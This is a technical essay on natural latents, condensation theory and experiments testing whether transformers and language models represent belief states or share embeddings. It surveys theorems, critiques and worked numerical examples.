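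Suppose one string Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits, and another string Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits. The shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ then has a length of

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of the data and O(…) allows for a constant factor. If both strings satisfy both conditions, a short program can compute either one from the other. For a million bits of data, the logarithm is only about 20.

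This version doesn't depend on what Alice and Bob believed about the channel beforehand. If the actual input and output match and have no shorter description, the input is a natural latent. If they are unrelated random strings, the empty string is a natural latent. But instead of agreeing on probabilities, both agents must now see the same strings.

The post's title refers to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender brings another drink of the same kind, although the two have never exchanged enough examples to define that kind. The theorem can explain this if both have found the same natural latent over the drinks in the bar. But the explanation assumes that both see the same individual drinks in the room, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". Both also need the same background knowledge and the same machine. Changing the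 machine alters the shortest program lengths by at most the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, which hardly matters for a million bits of data but could matter a lot for a few hundred.

Nobody can compute these shortest lengths in general. The definition also ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program that translates one agent's latent into the other's might take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

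### Dividing the same bits differently

Two agents who make identical predictions can have different natural latents if they divide the world into different observables. Let A, B and C be independent fair coin flips. Suppose Alice's observables are the pairs (C, A) and (C, B). Each pair determines C, and the pairs are independent given C, so her natural latent is C, which contains 1 bit.

Bob treats A as one observable and (C, B) as the other. He and Alice assign the same probability to every combination of the three flips, and his two observables together contain the same information as hers. But his observables are independent of each other, so his natural latent is a constant. The uniqueness theorem applies to each division separately and doesn't determine which one is right.

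The 2023 reviewers of Wentworth's work raised this as a general objection. Their example was a pair of particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. The two positions share information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two variables may share no information.

Suppose the centre of mass typically varies by about 10 centimetres, and the particles lie about 1 centimetre from it on opposite sides. If the centre of mass and the offset are independent and normally distributed, the two particles' positions have a correlation of 0.98 and share about 2.3 bits of information. The centre of mass and the offset share no information, although either pair completely specifies the state of the system.

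Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally. No sensible agent would use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent doesn't sense such mixtures by default. The agent can choose how to describe each patch, but this choice doesn't affect natural latents. For instance, swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" within one observable changes no entropy or mutual information.

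Physicists trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face a similar problem, and several have also turned to locality. They look for a definition that gives the same branches after any operation within a single patch of space, though operations that mix patches may change them.

The reviewers objected that describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is reasonable, even though it mixes all the particles together. They also doubted that one could allow only local changes of description, because many small changes in overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that involves the whole system.

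Locality explains why two animals or two cameras might start with similar observables, since each sensor responds to one place. But it doesn't determine how large the patches should be or where they should end. In the biased die example, the bias is far from redundant when each observable is a single roll, but much closer to redundant when each is a batch of 500 rolls. Two agents who respect locality could therefore still choose divisions with different natural latents.

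### Different senses

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argues that agents share concepts almost entirely because they are similar to each other. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if it explores the same world as an agent with a colour camera. Someone who could only smell would presumably form different concepts from someone who could only see. Harwood suspects that for any concept, he could design an observer whose senses prevent it from forming that concept.

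Wentworth answered that agents with different senses can still converge on the same concepts, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. Humans can't see infrared light, microwaves or radio waves, but they built instruments to detect all three and now have concepts for them. This answer applies to the camera example only if the colour-blind agent can build new instruments and has a reason to.

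Even two cameras of the same kind can record different things. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* describes Alice and Bob watching one room from opposite corners. Unlike in the uniqueness theorem, each has to work out the latent from their own view. If the two views are single, normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.3, they share 0.07 bits. But a latent that fully explains the correlation between the views contains at least 0.19 bits that Alice could learn only from Bob's view, and the same amount that Bob could learn only from hers. At a correlation of 0.99, each lacks about half a bit, which is far less than the views share. Observers whose views overlap heavily therefore lack much less of a shared concept relative to what they have in common.

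### Different goals and computing power

Harwood's main example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of pixels, each randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. At the end, the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half.

A player with plenty of memory could play perfectly by storing a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, without having the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A player under pressure to keep its program short would use those two categories instead, and would also play perfectly.

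Now suppose another player also needs a short program but scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the inner 4 × 4 square. This player needs the categories "edge" and "inside". Each half of the grid contains ten edge pixels and eight inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the edge. The two players' concepts therefore share no information, even though the players see the same world and have the same limits.

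The theory of natural latents makes no prediction about these categories. The colours of the pixels are independent at the start, so a constant is a natural latent over them, and the categories come entirely from the scoring rules. One commenter defended the hypothesis on similar grounds, arguing that it concerns the structure of the environment, not the agents' goals. If both players shared a board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

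A box of gas is a more favorable case for the hypothesis, because the gas has structure of its own. Wentworth argued that even an agent that wants to predict where one particular molecule will be has no better information to use than the temperature and pressure. Unless it can measure the molecules with extreme precision, collisions soon make its other data useless. However, he agreed that this argument depends on what the agent can observe. An agent with different senses could have different summaries.

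He also argued that some goals give an agent a reason to learn many natural abstractions. For example, if the players of a game might not find out how to win until late in the game, they do well to start by gathering resources and information and building tools that will be useful whatever the goal turns out to be. This resembles his theorem about agents that learn their task only after they have lost access to their data. An agent with one simple, permanent goal, such as the pixel player, has no such incentive.

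Wentworth's version of the hypothesis allows weaker or more specialised agents to use different concepts. It says that every environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that these agents use different subsets of it. An agent could do without any natural abstractions, but it would need vastly more computing power or data, for example to simulate the world particle by particle. So far, no theorem shows that the set is discrete.

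### Does physics have a single set of concepts?

In 2026, a critic with a background in physics accepted the theorems about natural latents but disputed the conclusions drawn from them about the real world. The theorems describe a property that a latent can have, but they don't show that the important quantities in nature have it or that every capable observer would find the same ones.

The critic argued that physics uses different theories at different scales, and that these theories often don't fit together neatly. For example, treating light as rays works well for lenses and shadows, but it predicts infinite brightness where a curved surface focuses light into a bright line, like the one inside a coffee cup. Wave theory predicts finite brightness and a pattern of fringes around the line, but physicists still use rays to explain the pattern's overall shape. If no single description works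 best at every scale, even an agent with data from all scales might end up with several sets of concepts that don't combine into one.

People design cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, and they choose what to photograph. Agents that learn from such data could converge because the data reflect human interests, even if other observers would divide the world differently.

Another of the critic's examples is weaker. Temperature is the average energy of motion in a simple gas, but not in a gas of photons, so no single microscopic property corresponds to it. The critic took this as a sign that temperature is just a useful summary. But a latent can be redundant even if it is calculated differently from each observable. In a hot oven, you can estimate the temperature from the speeds of the air molecules or from the spectrum of the radiation. The two calculations are different but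 give the same answer, and this agreement makes temperature a good natural latent.

The argument about scale is harder to answer because the theorem doesn't specify which observables an agent should start with. Two agents that work at different scales can both find natural latents without having any in common. Defenders reply that the world still limits which summaries work, even if observers choose what to measure. Whether an observer studies waves or rays, an arbitrary summary of the light won't predict the pattern in the cup.

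### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

Harwood worried that defenders could explain away any counterexample. If two agents had different concepts, a defender could blame their senses, surroundings, limits or goals. If the hypothesis covers only agents that match in all these ways, it is close to the claim that identical agents have identical concepts. He also noticed that people often agreed with him that many systems don't share concepts, but didn't count this as evidence against the hypothesis.

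According to Wentworth, one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis would be to find agents with different goals and constraints that fail to converge on the same concepts. Such a failure would count only if the agents live in mostly the same environment, have an incentive to become generally capable, and succeed in doing so. The last condition could be used to explain away failures unless researchers measure capability without looking at the agents' concepts, for instance by testing the agents on unfamiliar tasks.

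Alex Altair, another researcher, suggested a version that allows for degrees of similarity. A small change to an agent's goals should change its concepts only slightly, and a large change in its concepts should require exponentially different goals. Testing this would require ways to measure the distance between two sets of goals and between two sets of concepts. Harwood thought the idea was promising but hadn't found any work that tried it.

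## Can a whole system of overlapping concepts be unique?

A natural latent is a single variable that every observable reveals, but most of an agent's concepts apply to only some of what it observes. Suppose an agent tracks two oaks and a pine. An early spring affects all three trees, a good year for acorns affects only the oaks, and a broken branch affects only one tree. The agent needs some concepts that apply to all the trees, some that apply only to the oaks, and some that apply to a single tree.

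Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives conditions under which two agents must organise such knowledge in the same way. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) presents the theory as a way to explain why people can learn language from each other and why different neural networks learn representations that partly match.

### Notebooks with tags

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions, and a clerk looks up the answers in a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. The clerk hears all of a visitor's questions, then fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The total amount of text stored doesn't matter, but the clerk wants to fetch as little of it as possible.

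For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each notebook explains them separately, a clerk who needs both has to carry the same material twice. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, avoids this duplication. A single notebook on everything would too, but the clerk would have to carry all of it to answer any question.

In the formal version, the questions are about observables, and the notebooks are latents:

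1. Both agents start with the same observables X1, …, Xn and the same probabilities for them.
2. For each group A of observables, an agent has one latent Λ(A) that serves exactly that group. Many of these latents can be empty.
3. The latents that serve an observable must together determine its value.
4. To answer a question about a group B, the agent reads every latent that serves at least one observable in B.

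The cost of the answer is the conditioned score,

S(B) = Σ H(Λ(A) | all latents that serve A and more),

where the sum runs over every group A that overlaps B. The entropies are conditional because an agent that reads a narrow latent also reads all the wider ones above it, and can use them to shorten the narrow one. The score can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in question. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every B.

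### Two oaks and a pine

Let X1 and X2 be the conditions of the two oaks and X3 the condition of the pine. Each oak shows whether spring came early, whether it was a good acorn year and whether that oak lost a branch. The pine shows whether spring came early and whether it lost a branch. If these five facts are independent fair coin flips, an efficient condensation has the following latents:

| Latent | Trees it serves | Content | Bits |
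|---|---|---|---|
| Λ₁₂₃ | All three | Whether spring came early | 1 |
| Λ₁₂ | Both oaks | Whether it was a good acorn year | 1 |
| Λ₁ | First oak | Whether it lost a branch | 1 |
| Λ₂ | Second oak | Whether it lost a branch | 1 |
| Λ₃ | Pine | Whether it lost a branch | 1 |
| Λ₁₃, Λ₂₃ | One oak and the pine | Nothing | 0 |

This table compares its scores, in bits, with those of three other ways to store the same facts:

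| Question about | Efficient condensation | A full record for each tree | Everything in Λ₁₂₃ | Acorns moved to Λ₁₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oak | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The pine | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Both oaks | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| One oak and the pine | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three trees | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The efficient condensation reaches the minimum in every row, so it is perfect. Separate records are just as good for questions about one tree, so an agent's only reason to form shared concepts is that somebody might ask about several trees at once.

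The three trees have no exact natural latent. Each tree reveals whether spring came early, but the oaks still share 1 bit once that is known. Conditioning on the acorn year as well makes the trees independent, but the pine doesn't reveal the acorn year.

### What two condensations must share

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. For any group of observables, take all of Alice's latents that serve every member of the group, including those that also serve observables outside the group. Eisenstat proved that this collection is isomorphic to Bob's collection for the same group.

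Alice's and Bob's individual latents don't have to match. Bob's Λ₁₂ could store whether the answers to "Was spring early?" and "Was it a good acorn year?" are the same. His scores would be as low as Alice's, but his Λ₁₂ alone would share no information with hers. Once Λ₁₂₃ is included, each agent can work out the other's latent. For a single tree, the collection is a complete description of that tree, so the theorem adds nothing.

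The proof uses the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let U be Alice's collection for the oaks and V be Bob's. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, give two conditions that a perfect condensation must meet. First, each observable must determine all the latents that serve it, so either oak determines U. Second, the latents must depend on each other only through wider latents, so Bob's latents for one oak are independent of his latents for the other, given V. V therefore mediates between the oaks and, by the theorem, determines U. The same argument with Alice and Bob swapped shows that U determines V.

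For imperfect condensations, this argument gives

H(U|V) ≤ H(U|X1) + H(U|X2) + I(L1;L2|V),

where L1 and L2 are all of Bob's latents that serve the first and second oak. The first two terms are reconstruction errors, which measure how far each oak is from revealing Alice's concepts. The last is a Markov error, which measures how much Bob's latents for the two oaks share beyond V. Each further observable in the group adds one error of each kind.

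Both kinds of error are part of the excess score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

S(B) − H(X_B) = H(L_B|X_B) + D_B.

L_B stands for all the latents the agent reads, and D_B, a KL divergence, measures the dependence between them that wider latents don't explain. If both agents' scores are always within ε bits of the minimum, every error is at most ε. For a group of k observables, H(U|V) is then at most (2k − 1)ε bits, which is 3ε for the two oaks.

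As in the raffle, H(U|V) can equal its limit. If the second oak's reading is wrong about the acorn year 1% of the time, and Alice stores the first oak's reading in Λ₁₂ while Bob stores the second's, both sides of the inequality are 0.081 bits.

Eisenstat's general theorem also allows groups of observables in place of X1 and X2. This helps when no single observable reveals the concept but several together do. V must then contain every latent that serves at least one member of each group, so it may include information from neighbouring concepts. The theorem still shows that Bob has Alice's concept, but it identifies that concept less precisely.

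### Concepts that take many observations to learn

Gillen and Chiang illustrate condensation with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has a latent for the shared shape, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster. A model that generates the points one after another, each depending on all the earlier ones, is equally efficient for a question about all 36, but answering a question about the last point requires reading everything. Such a model lacks what *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls "local relevance", which means that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

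The clusters suit the theory because a single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre. A coin's bias is a harder case, because one flip gives little information about it. If the bias is used as the latent for every flip, the score for a question about one flip is far above the minimum.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat therefore sets out a different standard, almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents and keeps, in approximate form, the requirement that they depend on each other only through wider ones. A single observable no longer has to reveal a latent, but any sufficiently large set of the observables that the latent applies to must nearly determine it.

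Eisenstat's example is a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the biases, plus any private information that remains in each observation. A die's bias can be inferred only from many sums that include it.

How closely two such condensations match depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that any two serve sufficiently different sets of observables:

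- If both condensations are well separated, their latents match one to one.
- If only one is, each of its latents matches a set of latents in the other.
- If neither is, each latent is still nearly determined by a small set of latents in the other.

Eisenstat describes these results informally, without proofs, and considers the known examples somewhat artificial.

A random walk shows that two agents' latents may not match one to one. At each step, a walker moves one place left or right with equal probability. An agent can split the walk at some point, store the position there, and then split each part in the same way. Suppose Alice stores the position after step 8, which has an entropy of about 2.5 bits, and Bob stores the positions after steps 7 and 9. Bob's two positions leave half a bit of uncertainty about Alice's. Neither of his latents is the counterpart of hers, but together they contain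 most of the information in it.

The same difficulty arises in pictures. The position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are separate concepts if the tree is much larger than the branch, but the latents are not well separated if there are details of every size in between. A magnet near its critical temperature is an extreme case, because its regions of aligned atoms contain smaller islands, which contain still smaller ones. Eisenstat leaves open what the theorem implies about different ways of summarising such a system.

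*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that a low conditioned score implies both the reconstruction and Markov conditions of the new standard. The converse needs a stronger reconstruction assumption, because the new standard doesn't limit how much information is used to answer questions about just a few observables.

### How the assumptions compare with those for natural latents

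For two observables, the theories nearly coincide. If Λ is the only shared latent, the excess score for a question about X1 is H(Λ|X1), which is the strict redundancy error. For a question about both observables, the excess is I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2), which is the mediation error plus any uncertainty about Λ that remains when both observables are known. Gillen and Chiang show more generally that a natural latent with errors of at most ε gives a condensation with an excess of at most 2ε.

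With more observables, one condensation can contain several natural latents. For the two oaks, the natural latent is the spring and the acorn year together, and for an oak and the pine it is the spring alone. Gillen and Chiang prove that, for any group of observables, all the latents serving at least two members together form a weak natural latent, which can be determined even if any one observable is left out. For all three trees, this is the spring and the acorn year, since any two trees include an oak. A weak natural latent formed this way is a natural latent in the usual sense only if the group has no additional structure that just some of its members share.

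Almost perfect condensation also removes the need to group repeated observations by hand, which Wentworth and Lorell did with the die rolls. The rolls stay separate, and any large enough set of them can serve as a batch.

Like the theory of natural latents, condensation requires the agents to agree on the observables. If Bob treats the two oaks as a single observable, "the grove", the acorn year is information about that observable alone, so he has no separate latent for it, yet his condensation and Alice's are both perfect.

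Demski prefers to think of the observables as questions the agent cares about, which may already involve its concepts. On this reading, agents need to share their questions as well as their data. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain agreement between agents without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that once the observables are fixed, the mathematics of condensation singles out a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

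Condensation requires more efficiency than the theorem about natural latents does. Alice's natural latent is a function of any mediator Bob might use, however wasteful. The inequality for the oaks also allows some waste, because it includes only Alice's reconstruction errors and Bob's Markov error. If Bob kept everything in Λ₁₂₃, his Markov error would be zero, but we could conclude only that Alice's concepts are a function of everything he knows. To match their concepts group by group, both agents need low scores.

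### Data that don't condense

Some observables have no good condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 show whether they differ. Any two are independent, but together they determine the third. The minimum score is therefore 1 bit for a question about one observable, and 2 bits for a question about two or all three.

If every score were at its minimum, we could calculate the information in Λ₁₂₃ by adding the scores for single observables, subtracting those for pairs and adding the score for all three:

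(1 + 1 + 1) − (2 + 2 + 2) + 2 = −1.

A latent can't contain −1 bits, so no perfect condensation exists. The same calculation shows that at least one question must require a quarter of a bit more than the minimum. If each bit is replaced by a string of a million bits, the excess is at least 250,000 bits.

In such cases, what an agent stores depends on which questions it expects. If people usually ask about one observable, Alice should store the three bits separately, and she reads more bits than necessary only when somebody asks about all three. If people always ask about at least two, Bob can keep X1 and X2 in Λ₁₂₃ and never read more than necessary. Alice then stores nothing in Λ₁₂₃, while Bob stores 2 bits there. A perfect condensation avoids this conflict because it is the best choice for every question.

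### Is the cost realistic?

Demski finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by its results. Someone could treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as one question and store its answer separately. If storage doesn't count, the system that requires the least reading has a separate compressed answer for every possible question, and no shared concepts. If only storage counts, the best system compresses everything into a single block. Demski suggests that a theory that counts both storage and reading might produce useful abstractions between these extremes.

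Like Wentworth's theory, condensation ignores the work of computing an answer from the stored information. A smaller problem is that entropy allows fractions of a bit, while a written record doesn't. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per flip, but recording a single flip takes a whole bit. An agent could save space by compressing many flips together, but it would then have to read the whole block to answer a question about one of them. Real notebooks may therefore be unable to reach the scores the theory assigns them.

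### Finding a condensation

For a small table of probabilities, a perfect condensation is easy to find if one exists. In a perfect condensation, the latents that serve every member of a group contain exactly the information that each member reveals on its own. So you can work out this common part for every group, use it as that group's latent, and check the scores. But the number of groups grows quickly, from 7 for three observables to more than a million for 20, and a little noise can make every common part empty.

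No practical method is known for finding a good condensation of a large or noisy system. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) notes that Eisenstat's paper describes what a good condensation looks like but gives no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner instead took candidate concepts from existing tools for analysing neural networks, assigned each concept to the observables it was correlated with, and calculated the scores.

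He first tried this on artificial data with eight observables and seven shared yes-or-no facts. A sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are active only occasionally, achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each observable separately. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, did much worse.

The order reversed in a test with the language model GPT-2, where the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. Each of the sparse autoencoder's features picked out one word, while each principal component split off about a fifth of the words. If the words are equally likely, a feature that picks out one word carries 0.14 bits, and one that splits off a fifth of them carries 0.72. The score therefore depended on whether the tool's features suited the kind of fact that the observables shared.

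Kirchner had to choose how to turn continuous features into yes-or-no concepts and how to decide which observables each concept served. He doubts that his method would work on much longer texts. He also didn't test the correspondence theorem, which would require finding two good condensations independently and checking whether their concepts match.

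## Do trained neural networks store the same structure?

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. Engineers have grafted parts of one network onto another and merged whole networks, which would be surprising if every network stored information in its own unrelated way. But a successful graft doesn't show what the networks have in common, or whether that is what the theorems predict.

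The most precise prediction is that an agent predicting a sequence perfectly while storing as little as possible keeps only its posterior over the future. If the sequence comes from a known process, researchers can calculate this posterior and look for it inside a trained network.

### Looking for beliefs in a network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data generated by hidden Markov models. The networks received only the symbols and learned to predict the next one. An ideal observer given the same symbols would keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far.

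One simple process outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows this pattern but joins at an unknown point. When the process outputs x, the observer's belief η changes to

η′(j) ∝ Σᵢ η(i) · P(x, j|i),

where P(x, j|i) is the probability that the process, when it is in state i, outputs x and moves to state j. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the following beliefs:

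| Symbols seen | Belief that the next step is "0", "1" or "random" | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance of a 1 after one more 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol but lead to different predictions one step later. A network that represents them differently must therefore store information about the future beyond the next symbol. If every belief gave different odds for the next symbol, nobody could tell a stored belief from a stored prediction of that symbol.

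Shai and colleagues first trained a network on a process with three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the network's 64 activations at each position in a sequence to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal, even for inputs left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle. But each belief in this process gives different next-symbol probabilities, so the network might have stored only those probabilities.

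Their second process outputs two random bits, then a third that shows whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. However, the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

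The minimal map theorem doesn't quite predict this result, because a transformer can look back at every earlier symbol and could recompute what it needs instead of storing it. The theorem also leaves the format of the memory open. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation in trained transformers is therefore an empirical discovery.

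### Does the network store anything else?

A successful regression shows that the activations at least approximately determine the belief. The two are isomorphic only if the belief also determines the activations, so that the network stores nothing extra. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, came closer to testing this by counting the dimensions a network uses.

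They ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single symbol, one of 432. An agent could represent its beliefs about the five processes separately or jointly. Suppose one hidden bit has a 90% chance of being 1 and an independent one has a 70% chance. The agent can store these two numbers, or it can store the probabilities of all four combinations: 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. Each format can be computed from the other, so they are isomorphic and the minimal map theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

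For the five processes, separate beliefs vary in 10 dimensions and joint beliefs in 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, close to the 10 predicted for separate beliefs and far below the 135 predicted for joint ones. Larger networks, with enough room for all 242 dimensions, also tended to use the separate format.

This leaves little room for anything besides the beliefs, although the other 5% of the variance could contain information. The experiment also has the same weakness as the fractal result, because each belief about a process corresponds to a different prediction of its next output.

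Storing a separate belief about each hidden variable loses information if the variables are correlated given the data. Suppose two hidden bits are random, and a signal shows both correctly half the time and is otherwise noise. If it shows two 1s, the chance that both bits are 1 is 5/8, and each of the other combinations has a chance of 1/8. Each bit is 1 with probability 3/4, but multiplying these probabilities gives only 9/16 for two 1s. An agent that stores only the two separate probabilities loses about 0.07 bits of information.

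The researchers created this situation by replacing some of the symbols with random ones. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, the representations later expanded and the networks predicted better. So for part of their training, the networks stored less than the posterior, even though this made their predictions worse.

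The tendency toward separate beliefs was weaker in recurrent networks, an older design that carries memory forward from step to step. Small ones used about 10 dimensions, but the pattern was less clear in larger ones. Shai and colleagues still see their results as grounds for optimism about what networks learn. Kumar and colleagues had questioned such optimism in 2025, hypothesizing that representations in deep networks are "fractured" and "entangled".

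### From artificial symbols to language models

Real text has no known hidden Markov model, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a hidden variable to text written by a language model. At each token (a word or word fragment), the paper's method nudged the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. These directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens before moving to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text.

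A linear regression recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction from the new network with an R² of 0.49. On the same text, a control network reached 0.41, although it had been trained on text where the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can come from learning how they follow one another. As expected, this advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch.

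The network's arrangement of the eight directions gave clearer evidence. Jerpelea averaged the network's activations for each direction, using only text from before the first switch, and checked whether the eight averages formed a ring. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control networks.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six existing language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model, without training them on hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, linear regressions recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, across 40 processes.

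These scores are less impressive than they look, because similar regressions often did surprisingly well on sequences where each symbol depended on at most the one before. A better test compares how much the activations and the next-symbol probabilities reveal about the belief. The activations revealed more in two of the four families of processes. The result was mixed in the third, and in the fourth the belief can't be distinguished from the next-symbol probabilities.

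Balcells and colleagues also changed the models' activations to match a different belief. The predictions then moved towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This suggests that the models use the information they store. However, every belief includes a prediction of the next symbol, and that part alone could have caused the change. It is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

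The models were also far from ideal observers. Their outputs were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols, even though their activations contained enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues deliberately chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for others.

### When equal predictions force equal embeddings

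These experiments compare a network to an ideal observer. One can also compare two networks to each other and ask whether they must store the same things if they make the same predictions. In general they need not, but most language models and image classifiers share a final step that removes much of the freedom. They turn the input x into a vector f(x), called the embedding, and they have another vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is

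P(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a uniqueness theorem for such models. Suppose two of them have embeddings with the same number of dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Suppose also that the embeddings and output vectors vary in every available dimension, which is called the diversity condition. Then a single invertible matrix A turns one model's embeddings into the other's:

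f(x) = A f′(x).

To see why, pick a reference output y₀ and take the logarithm of the odds against it:

ln( P(y|x) / P(y₀|x) ) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so each output gives one linear equation that connects their embeddings. For example, suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the outputs are "cat", "dog" and "ship". For some picture, both models give log-odds relative to "ship" of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". If the first model's "cat" and "dog" output vectors differ from its "ship" vector by (1, 0) and (0, 1), its embedding must be (3, 1). If the second model's differ by (1, 1) and (1, −1), its embedding must be (2, 1). For every picture, the first model's coordinates are the sum and difference of the second model's.

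If the only outputs were "cat" and "ship", there would be one equation for two coordinates, so the models could store anything in the remaining dimension. The diversity condition therefore requires more outputs than dimensions. A language model such as GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because it has about 50,000 possible outputs and far fewer dimensions.

Under this condition, the embedding is isomorphic to the posterior over the next output. It can't distinguish two texts that give the same probabilities for the next word, even if they give different probabilities for later words. Any such distinction has to be in an earlier layer. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where transformers may keep most of their beliefs about the distant future.

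### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the theorem fails badly if they are only close in KL divergence. They construct pairs of models whose embeddings stay fixed while the output vectors get longer, which makes both models more certain of the same answers. The last column of this table would be 1 if a linear map connected the two sets of embeddings:

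| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence almost vanishes, but the embeddings remain unrelated, because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose two models are nearly certain that a picture shows a cat, but one gives "dog" a chance of one in a million and the other one in a billion. This difference adds only about 0.00001 bits to the divergence, but it changes the log-odds of "dog" by 6.9, and the embedding depends on the log-odds. As with Alice's and Bob's million-bit channel, a disagreement about improbable events can produce very different representations.

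Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an image classifier twice, with embeddings of only two dimensions. One version put trucks between cars and ships, and the other put them between cars and horses. The two performed almost equally well, but their embeddings had a mean canonical correlation of just 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two versions' predictions differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The result shows that networks with similar accuracy can have different embeddings, but not that networks with similar predictions can.

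They also propose a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives more weight to differences in unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, the dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. With two dimensions, the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.25, but the two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart. With 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

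In a simpler classification task, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar embeddings. Greater size may therefore produce some of the agreement that the theorem can't guarantee.

### Factors that the data don't determine

Long before large neural networks existed, psychologists used factor analysis to explain people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved factors, such as general intelligence. Wentworth and Lorell give these models as an example of scientific concepts that need justification.

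If there are several normally distributed factors, one problem is that they can be rotated into different factors that fit the data equally well. For example, two independent factors for verbal and numerical ability explain the scores exactly as well as their rescaled sum and difference. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) explains that a related method, independent component analysis, avoids this by assuming that the factors are not normally distributed. But rotation is fairly harmless by the standard of isomorphism, because either pair can be calculated from the other.

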